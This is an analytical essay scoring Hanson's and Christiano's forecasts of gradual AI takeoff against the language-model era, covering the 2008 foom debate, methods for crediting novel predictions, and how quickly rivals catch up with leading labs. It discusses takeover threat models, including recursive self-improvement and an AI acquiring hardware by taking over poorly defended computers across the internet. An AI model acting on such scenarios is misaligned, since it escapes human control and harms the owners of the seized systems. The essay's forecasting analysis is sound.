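# Forecasts of gradual AI progress by Hanson and Christiano, scored against the language-model era

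## The forecasts and how they can be scored

In AI safety, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since 2008 about how long it will last and how much AI will have changed the world before it starts. Some expect a *fast takeoff*, or "foom", that lasts hours to months, usually happens inside a single project, and starts before AI has changed the world much. *Gradualists* expect steady progress, with useful systems all along the way. The two best known are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Their main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. These *pessimists* expect a fast takeoff that probably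 kills everyone.

Hanson and Christiano, both gradualists, also made forecasts about the years before takeoff. Many of these can now be compared with the record of language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. How much that record favors the gradualists depends partly on what the pessimists expected for the same years.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in November and December 2008, in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. MIRI published the posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

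Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to improve those tools, and to keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI programs should do better than Engelbart's team.

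Hanson counted four jumps so far to a much faster rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. But the pioneers of farming and industry gained only a modest lead, since their neighbors could copy them and trade with them.

Yudkowsky thought economic history was the wrong guide to AI progress. He argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers thinking at human speed, so it might not hold once faster minds exist. His preferred precedents were the first self-copying molecules, which no one could have predicted by extending earlier trends, and the human brain. He expected a "foom", in which an AI past a certain level of skill would redesign itself, use the better design to find further improvements, and gain a growing lead over everyone else. Hanson estimated that this would require growth of over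 twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that the figure did not sound right, and that his argument would be the same if the foom took two years.

Much of the exchange was about the relative importance of *content*, meaning accumulated knowledge, and *architecture*, meaning the basic design of a mind. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights, which a single project might discover. Hanson gave far more weight to content, which takes many people to gather.

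Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, considered its impact and risk almost unprecedented, and wanted some people working on how to make it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put his own estimate under 1% and took Yudkowsky's to be over 10%. In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson argued against it, but granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the possibility.

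### Christiano's restatement

Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed copies of particular human brains running on computers. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying, and Christiano became the leading gradualist, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018) rests on two premises: before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one, and that worse one will already have an enormous effect. If so, the most capable systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. Christiano called this a *slow takeoff* and defined it by how fast the world economy grows, which can be measured. Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano,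 2021). He could accept the first premise in some sense but not the second, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

The word "slow" is misleading because, in Christiano's account, a slow takeoff changes the world sooner, since the intermediate systems matter, and the whole process may still take only a few years. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AIs able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs able to do all of them.

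Takeoff speed matters for safety because it determines what people have time to do. In a slow takeoff, Alexander explains, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and see how they respond, and governments can get involved before the danger is extreme. Many companies and states would share control, so policy work would matter a lot. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so researchers would need a finished theory of alignment beforehand, developed without trial and error, and whoever ran the leading project would decide the outcome. But one commenter whom Alexander quotes found a slow takeoff potentially more frightening, because the strategic situation would keep changing, which would disrupt any careful plan, and crude systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence appeared.

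Hanson and Christiano look like optimists only in comparison with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected the next change in the economy's growth rate to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. Christiano wrote in the 2018 essay that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, seemed very likely. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and Christiano has given something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario perhaps a 10% to 20% chance. A fast takeoff would therefore count against Christiano only to a limited extent, since even someone certain of it would have given it only three times the probability he did.

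### What counts as a novel prediction

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether facts that a theory predicted support it more than facts it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the main positions, several of which apply to forecasts about AI.

Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people unacquainted with the theory would have expected a different outcome, one that would have refuted it. He complained that followers of Marxist history and Freudian psychoanalysis could explain any event once it had happened. Hanson's grandest claim of 2008, that the historical series of growth rates would continue, took little risk by this standard. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson gave that failure a probability of between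 a quarter and a half.

Imre Lakatos applied the test to research programs, long-running lines of work with a *hard core* of claims that members never give up and a *protective belt* of side assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. Lakatos accepted such adjustments as long as the program kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions came true. Both sides of the takeoff dispute rely on side assumptions. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sudden jump over earlier software. Christiano replied that too few people had cared about the problem to fill in the intermediate steps. This side assumption can be tested, because Christiano also expected far fewer such jumps once AI attracted trillions of dollars. Without that forecast, his reply would look like an attempt to rescue his view from a counterexample.

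Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Elie Zahar, and later John Worrall, asked instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's mechanics allows, but Zahar argued that Einstein did not use that shift in constructing general relativity, so the theory deserves credit for accounting for it. By the same standard, the smooth improvement of chess engines, ships and computers cannot count as a success of the gradualist view, because Christiano used it as a reason to expect smooth progress in AI.

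Alan Musgrave added that a prediction is novel only if the best available rival theory does not also imply it. This is the most important condition when two camps compete.

The reason to score AI forecasts is to find out whose grounds are good. A successful prediction can help show this even if, as some philosophers hold, a hypothesis gains no extra support from being stated before the evidence. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing irrelevant, and held that people who admire a successful prediction are really admiring the independent grounds its author must have had. Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows how success can be evidence of such grounds. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the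 last toss, and Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

If two forecasters make the same predictions about AI progress before takeoff and disagree only about takeoff itself, their track records cannot show whose view of takeoff is better. Alexander thought Christiano and Yudkowsky were close to that position. Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden end.

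A *novel prediction* is a forecast that someone derived from a view before anyone knew the outcome, and that was less likely under rival views.

### How much credit a success earns

The last clause of that definition has an exact form:

credit = (probability one side gave the outcome) ÷ (probability the rival gave it)

After each result, a bystander multiplies the odds between the two views by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one view gave that result divided by the probability the other gave it. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic in a 2008 example. One person gives 80% to a coin having come up heads, which is odds of 4 to 1. An equally rational second person hears this and answers 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. The second person must then hold separate evidence favoring tails by 12 to 1.

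In an invented example, a gradualist gives a 95% chance that some measure of AI ability will stay on its trend for the next few years. A pessimist who expects the break to come later gives 80%. If the trend holds, the result favors the gradualist by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19, and a bystander who started at even odds should move to 54% for the gradualist. Five independent successes of this kind multiply to about 2.4, which takes the bystander to 70%. If the trend breaks, the factor is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or a quarter, so one failure cancels about eight successes.

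The result depends heavily on whether the rival *predicted* the outcome (said it would happen), *allowed* it (held a view compatible with it) or *ruled it out* (said it would not happen). The figures below, also invented, are for a gradualist who gave the outcome 95%.

| The pessimist... | Pessimist's probability | Gradualist's credit if it happens | Gradualist's credit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
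| predicted it | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| allowed it and thought it likely | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| allowed it without leaning either way | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| ruled it out | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

The only pair of actual probabilities from 2008 gives equally lopsided credit. This calculation uses 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky as the probability that a single AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If machine intelligence arrives without this happening, Hanson's credit is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. If it does happen, Yudkowsky's credit is 10. Hanson would get more credit in the first case if Yudkowsky's true figure was well above 10%, which Hanson's phrase "over 10%" allows.

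Multiplying credits is valid only when the successes are independent. Suppose the five successes are five test scores for the same family of models, all rising because developers keep spending more on computing. A pessimist who has seen one curve hold will expect the others to hold too, and may give each a 95% chance. The other four ratios are then 1, and the combined credit for all five curves is 1.19, the same as for one.

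Simple extrapolation is a third competitor, which extends the line on a graph without any theory of AI. When a trend holds, extrapolation does as well as a gradualist's forecast. In 2008 Yudkowsky conceded that he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, though he refused to extend it past the arrival of superintelligence. To beat extrapolation, a gradualist has to forecast something that the old trend does not show. Christiano did so when he forecast that weaker AI would transform the economy first, since world output (the total value of goods and services produced in a year) had been doubling only about every 25 years.

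"Staying on trend" also needs a definition. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do.) If a score has been rising by two points a year and one new system raises it by twenty, that is a *trend break*, or discontinuity, of ten years. AI Impacts extends the old curve by judgment, so the choice of curve can determine whether a result counts as a break. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that, however abrupt the final event, someone could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. Forecasters can address this problem by naming the measure in advance.

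A harder problem is that the formula needs probabilities, and the debaters seldom gave any. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. The blogger 1a3orn, who scored the 2013 book in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), therefore used a looser test and asked whose follower would have been more surprised by later events. 1a3orn found that Hanson probably came out a little ahead, but complained that looking for clear predictions in 700 pages was painful. Several readers disputed the verdicts, and some would have reversed them. One distinguished the skill of forecasters from that of astrologers, who write things that later readers will take for correct predictions, and suggested that a forecast might have been astrology if people still argue about how it came out after its date has passed. The surprise test is the credit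 formula with the scorer's guesses in place of the missing probabilities, and the scorer makes those guesses already knowing how things turned out.

A forecast from either debate therefore has to face four questions:

1. Did its author write it down before anyone knew the outcome?
2. Could both sides have measured the outcome and agreed that the forecast had failed?
3. Did the rival predict that outcome, allow it or rule it out?
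4. What had happened by December 2026?

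## Hanson's forecast that advances would spread between AI projects

### Why Hanson expected small leads

Hanson doubted that one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because competitors in most industries stay fairly close together. In "Friendliness Factors", a November 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he asked how far ahead the best of several firms would finish if they competed to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed fifteen factors that affect the size of the lead. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, when one win makes the next easier, or when the first firm to seize a resource can easily defend it. Leads are smaller when firms can find out what the others are doing, build to the same standards, or need inputs from each other.

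The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. Hanson thought the main reason was that information had come to leak more easily, partly because people shared more standards. He expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide too, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those around farming and industry.

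Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He focused mostly on recursivity and on the advantage that builds up with each win, and thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

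Hanson applied the argument to AI in "Shared AI Wins", a December 6 post. He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People then learn what works, the popular approaches lock in, and competitors turn to small variations on them. He thought AI looked so varied in 2008 because visionaries always take incompatible approaches, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards. If he was right, AI designs would converge, and groups that shared improvements would beat loners who started from scratch.

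### Why Yudkowsky expected advances to stay put

Hanson was answering "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post Yudkowsky had published three days earlier. In it Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might be wrong about this. In that future, many specialized AIs would trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy. Yudkowsky did not think his own analysis allowed such an outcome.

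He first objected to the idea of specialized machines. He argued that any human ability draws on many parts of the brain that pass information to one another, so a machine that could only do biology research would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008, nobody could buy learned content and plug it into a new program, so developers trained each new program from raw examples. Even two AIs running the same code would end up with thoughts in different languages if each saw an apple for the first time and built its own concepts around it. Improvements to an AI's code would also be hard to trade, since an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. The gains, and the further gains built on them, would stay with the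 AI that made them. AIs that could understand and adapt each other's algorithms would already be able to do AI research, so a fast takeoff would probably have begun by then.

Yudkowsky wrote that if AI projects at the time of takeoff still had completely incompatible designs, any self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread". He accepted that this might change, but said it was up to Hanson to show that it would. He made an exception for AIs built alike so that they could trade. He thought humans would be in danger even if AIs did share their improvements, since nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain.

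If an advance stays with the project that made it, a small team can win. 1a3orn notes in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that Yudkowsky estimated during the 2011 debate that about ten insights were still missing, and said that one or two might matter most. Yudkowsky's institute had sought money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI.

### How designs, improvements and content spread

AI designs did converge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that by 2023 almost the whole field used neural networks, mostly of one kind, the *transformer*, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Improvements then passed easily between projects, because a better transformer helps with speech recognition, language and images, and any company can adopt it. Yudkowsky had already softened his view slightly in a later part of the debate volume, where he noted that chess programs had gained from shared techniques.

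Learned content is harder to judge. Developers now routinely adapt networks that others have trained to their own tasks. They have done this with BERT, an early language model from Google, and with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In 2008, Yudkowsky had observed that nobody wrote AI programs this way.

Researchers can also merge networks by averaging their *weights*, the numbers a network learns in training. In *Diffusion Soup*, Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues trained image generators on separate portions of a dataset and averaged their weights. The combined model drew on all the portions, and the researchers could add or remove one by averaging again, without further training. But a reader of 1a3orn's review pointed out that this kind of merging only works if the networks share the same starting weights and early training. Merging such closely related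 networks comes near to the exception Yudkowsky had allowed.

*Distillation* works even between models with quite different designs, because the developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. By 2023 hobbyists were using text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta.

At the frontier, though, companies have mostly trained each new generation from scratch. One reader of the review thought this waste followed from Yudkowsky's view and was very surprising on Hanson's. Yudkowsky had written that sharing the data and repeating the learning would get easier as computing got cheaper, which is roughly what companies do when they train separate models on much the same text. Another reader suggested there is little to gain from combining two language models that have already learned the same things.

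Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tentatively concludes that retraining from scratch would not stop progress from accelerating.

Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. He wrote that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Cyc's founder thought, serious AI projects should import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. This was his most specific forecast about what content projects would share, and it failed because the leading systems never needed Cyc's knowledge.

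Hanson was right that designs and improvements would spread between AI projects. His record on learned content is mixed, because developers reuse it heavily when they adapt or imitate a model but much less when they build the most capable ones. In nearly all these cases human researchers did the copying, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing about AIs that trade with each other.

### How long rivals take to catch up

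In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a *reasoning model*, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. About four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model called R1. R1 was *open-weight*, meaning DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run and modify it. People can use a *closed* model only through its owner's service.

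R1 did well on tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they consider two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

The research firm RedMonk also compared usefulness, in a September 2026 analysis that the Japanese trade site @IT summarized. It measured against the Anthropic and OpenAI models of November 2025, which it found far more useful than earlier ones. It judged that open-weight models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest, a delay of five to eight months.

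Other researchers take an open model's test score and work out how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the delay in days. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI security institute also studied models' cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

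| Source | Date | Ability | Delay of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Frontier test scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

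The delay varies among open models as well. Raschka put Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, 177 days behind.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly since October 2025, from about 7 points to 8 on Epoch's index. The newer figure is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But its 90% confidence interval runs from 7 to 11 points, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, so the change may be noise. In cybersecurity, the UK institute found that open models were catching up. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the period it was made in. For instance, once the best models have nearly solved a test, it barely shows the differences between models.

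Among the leading closed laboratories, the ranking depends on the test. In RedMonk's comparison, an OpenAI model came first at repairing real software and an Anthropic model second, but Anthropic led on a broader set of work tasks. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of any public model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, and OpenAI and Google were in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that 18-point gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

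These leads last months, and the models are commercially available. This fits Hanson's picture much better than the one in which a small team leaves everyone behind. The leading projects are huge companies that sell their output to the world. 1a3orn points out that even a startup that is frugal by the standards of the field needs a machine that would have been the most powerful supercomputer of 2008. But Hanson had pictured a broad economy of AI builders who trade with each other, and a handful of companies that each train a general-purpose model doesn't closely match that either.

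### Reasons the gap could widen

Several factors on Hanson's list have begun to favor larger leads. One is how much competitors can learn about each other's work. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. RedMonk found that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights is getting longer, and that the delays are now more often for commercial reasons than for safety review. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Moonshot AI tightened its license terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

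The trend is not uniform. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss after years of closed models, and about half of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some form. Still, when the evaluation group METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Distillation is also becoming harder. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to it, though several laboratories deny this. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation. The reasoning that models write out before answering is useful for distillation, and companies increasingly hide it. The United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate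 that Chinese laboratories' lag, recently three to six months, could grow to nine months.

All the delays in the table are between released models. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI thinks the true gap may therefore be more than four months. This matters for Hanson's argument because a rival cannot distill a model it has no access to. A laboratory that kept its best tools to itself, as UberTool planned to, would still lose ideas through departing staff and published papers, but it would cut off one of the main ways followers now keep up.

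### The 2023 review and its critics

Hanson's forecasts that advances would spread between AI projects account for much of his slight lead in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn used only claims from the debate volume, to avoid picking out the best or worst predictions from two long careers, and kept only those on which the following fifteen years had produced strong evidence. Hanson or Yudkowsky had made most of these claims more than once. 1a3orn admitted to skimming parts of the volume and invited readers to send in anything missing.

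1a3orn thought five of the claims were fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, narrowly, on his view that AI would arrive before brain emulations. Hanson won on the importance of computing power, the exchange of learned content, and the spread of improvements between projects. 1a3orn declined to judge two more claims, about human knowledge and simple designs. The overall verdict ranged from a tie to a large win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each topic gets.

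Hanson's three-to-two lead is weaker than it looks, because two of his wins are for nearly the same forecast. 1a3orn says the question about improvements mirrors the one about content, and Yudkowsky based both of his answers on incompatible designs. If the two count as one forecast, the score is tied at two.

Readers also disputed individual verdicts in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. At least two would have decided the content question in Yudkowsky's favor, because companies keep retraining their models from scratch. One of them thought it was too early to judge most of the debate and would have scored only a few points, giving Yudkowsky short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson computing power, heavy investment and large commercial projects.

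Another reader thought the review was too generous to Hanson. The reader argued that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work at all, since he expected intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills. "Shared AI Wins" gives good support for this reading. A few lines after the forecast about standards, Hanson calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. The field did converge, but on something much closer to the approach he was mocking than to Cyc. 1a3orn answered that Hanson had already lost a point over Cyc, and conceded that he might lose another for believing that skills would be hard to acquire, but the relevant passages were too vague to score.

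In the same exchange, a reader argued that the advances behind GPT-4 came down to a few simple ideas. 1a3orn replied that the old dispute over large and small insights could mean several things. The evidence favors Hanson if the question is whether many people in many places would contribute the improvements, but Yudkowsky if it is whether the finished system would have an elegant design.

### Whether the forecast was novel

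Hanson's forecast that designs would converge and improvements would spread meets most of the conditions for a novel prediction. He published it in 2008, when, according to Yudkowsky, the projects at conferences on human-level AI all had different designs. Anyone extending that pattern would have expected the variety to last. Hanson's grounds were general, and a historian of technology with no opinion about AI might have made the same forecast. That does not reduce Hanson's credit relative to Yudkowsky, who expected something else.

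Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing in large part about whether designs would stay incompatible, and Yudkowsky used the state of the field in 2008 as evidence for his side. It is therefore a weak defense of Yudkowsky to say that he never ruled the outcome out because he was describing what would happen if designs stayed incompatible, which they did not.

Hanson's forecast is imprecise. He gave no date by which designs would converge and no figure for how large a lead would prove him wrong, so a six-month lead can count as evidence for either him or Yudkowsky. Neither man gave a probability. If Hanson's view made it 80% likely that improvements would spread widely between projects, and Yudkowsky's made it 25% likely, Hanson's credit is 0.80 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2. Both percentages are guesses, but almost any reasonable pair gives Hanson more credit than a trend that both men expected to continue would.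 The forecast about learned content adds little because the evidence is mixed.

Nobody has yet been able to test whether one project could pull away during takeoff itself, the question that mattered most to both of them. A three-month delay means little in an economy that doubles every 25 years, because output grows by only about 0.7% in three months. But Hanson expected the economy eventually to double every week to month. In three months, it would grow about eightfold if it doubled monthly and about 8,000-fold if it doubled weekly. Followers could stay close only if copying sped up by a similar factor, including the slow parts such as getting chips and training a new model.

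## Hanson's forecasts about what would drive progress and how long it would take

An AI's ability depends partly on how much computing and data go into it, so improving it requires getting chips and training new models, which takes time. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much computing and data would matter. Hanson expected AI to improve through thousands of small insights, a huge stock of knowledge and cheaper hardware. Yudkowsky expected most of the improvement to come from a few deep ideas about how minds work, so a small group with ordinary computers might build a human-level AI. In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of New York, which comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

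Hanson also forecast which route would lead to human-level AI and how long it would take. A fair score has to include these forecasts, which did much worse.

### Computing power

If better algorithms are enough, an AI could improve itself overnight on the machine it already has. If it needs more computing power, it has to buy, rent or steal hardware, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about hardware in a December 2008 comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Twenty years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used Moore's law to project the power of 2008's supercomputers, and had judged that it would match the human brain's. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been about right on the hardware but had probably overestimated how much of it a mind needs. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's.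 He argued that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons firing only about 100 times a second must make its algorithms very inefficient. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

Hanson wrote less about hardware. In July 2011 he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and he gave new architecture only a little of the credit for recent successes. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing.

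Progress over the next decade fit Hanson's forecasts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the deep learning boom from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Its designers wrote their code to run on graphics processors, which let them train a far larger network in about a week than would otherwise have been practical. From then until 2020, the amount of computing developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, and 1a3orn judges that each doubling was nearly always key to the better results.

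Sixteen doublings in eight years multiply computing by about 65,000. Under a common version of Moore's law, in which computing per dollar doubles every two years, hardware would improve only 16-fold in that time. Most of the remaining factor of about 4,000 has to come from bigger budgets, longer runs and chips better suited to the work. The falling hardware costs that Hanson remarked on therefore explain only a small part of the growth.

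Moravec deserves more credit than Hanson for foreseeing the importance of computing, because he named an amount of computing and a year. Hanson deserves credit on this point only in comparison with Yudkowsky, who knew Moravec's argument and rejected it.

Yudkowsky's desktop estimate could still be right, because it was a guess about what a good enough designer could do, and nobody knows how small a computer can run a human-level mind. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". That may be true, but he could have given the same explanation however much computing AI turned out to need.

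Yudkowsky's forecast about how people would build AI did fail. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a December 2008 post, he listed five ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural networks on it. Companies have since done something very close to this. Yudkowsky accepted that two other methods on the list, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work, but he did not say so of this one. He also complained that people who built an AI without understanding it could not predict whether it would turn out well, a problem developers still have.

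In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he could not rule out that some large agency would build it on enormous machines. In "Hard Takeoff" he had imagined an AI whose self-improvement had become very slow getting more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. He thought that would be quite a speedup even if 10,000 times as much computing made the AI improve only ten times as fast.

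Algorithms have mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. One measure of their contribution is how much less computing a new method needs to match an old method's score. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much computing as before and a method that is ten times as efficient. The result is what the old method would have achieved with 1,000 times the computing, so on a logarithmic scale two-thirds of the gain comes from computing and one-third from algorithms. This division makes sense only if the two contributions are independent, and with AlexNet they were not, because the designers' most useful idea was a way to use more computing.

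By 2023, 1a3orn thought that the richest laboratories probably had enough computing power and that finding the right algorithms and data had become the bigger obstacle. This gives Yudkowsky some support, but he had expected that a small team could do without the enormous data centers these laboratories had.

### Small insights and large ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about insights than their slogans suggest. In November 2008 Hanson listed points on which they seemed to agree, including that programmers might build AI from "a few big and lots of little insights". He thought insight sizes roughly followed a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. In 2011 he gave the example of locomotives, which became faster and more efficient mostly through small steps. Yudkowsky replied that he also expected a superintelligence to progress in small steps, but only after some very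 large initial insights.

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, OpenAI head Sam Altman supported Hanson's picture when he described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But both models are transformers, and someone who thinks big ideas drive progress could count the transformer as one. Hanson had answered this kind of objection in 2011, when he reported that older AI researchers usually recognize a new architecture as a rearrangement of older ones.

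Hanson and Yudkowsky never said how to count insights, so neither forecast could clearly fail. Hanson later pointed to citations as a possible measure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he notes that, measured by citations per paper, progress is not "lumpy" in any academic field, meaning it does not come in a few big pieces. But citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may be quite different from its effect on what AI can do.

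### Human knowledge

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which have lived in their own way for millions of years but do not lead in any branch of science because they lack the necessary brain architecture. In reply, Hanson imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains left in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated so much more knowledge, and that an AI in a basement would have the same disadvantage.

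Hanson wrote in December 2008 that AI builders would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a good description of what they now do. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes how much work goes into choosing the mixture, such as whether computer code should make up 5% or 15% of it. Google credited 18 people with the work on data in its paper on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, more than it credited with the architecture.

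Yudkowsky also expected AIs to use human writing, so this prediction was not unique to Hanson. In 2011 Yudkowsky described an AI that would copy huge amounts of information from the internet and absorb it quickly because it would already understand what it read. The two men differed on whether understanding would come before reading, and Hanson did better here because language models gain their understanding by reading. Hanson also did better on how much data AIs would need. Yudkowsky had said that a well-designed mind should need less data than a human, but language models need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

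The word "content" is ambiguous, however. Hanson explained in 2008 that he meant anything inside the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not just facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. In 2011 he added that if Yudkowsky's "architecture" consisted of a million little pieces, he would call most of it content. Yudkowsky counted some knowledge as architecture, including knowing to look for causes.

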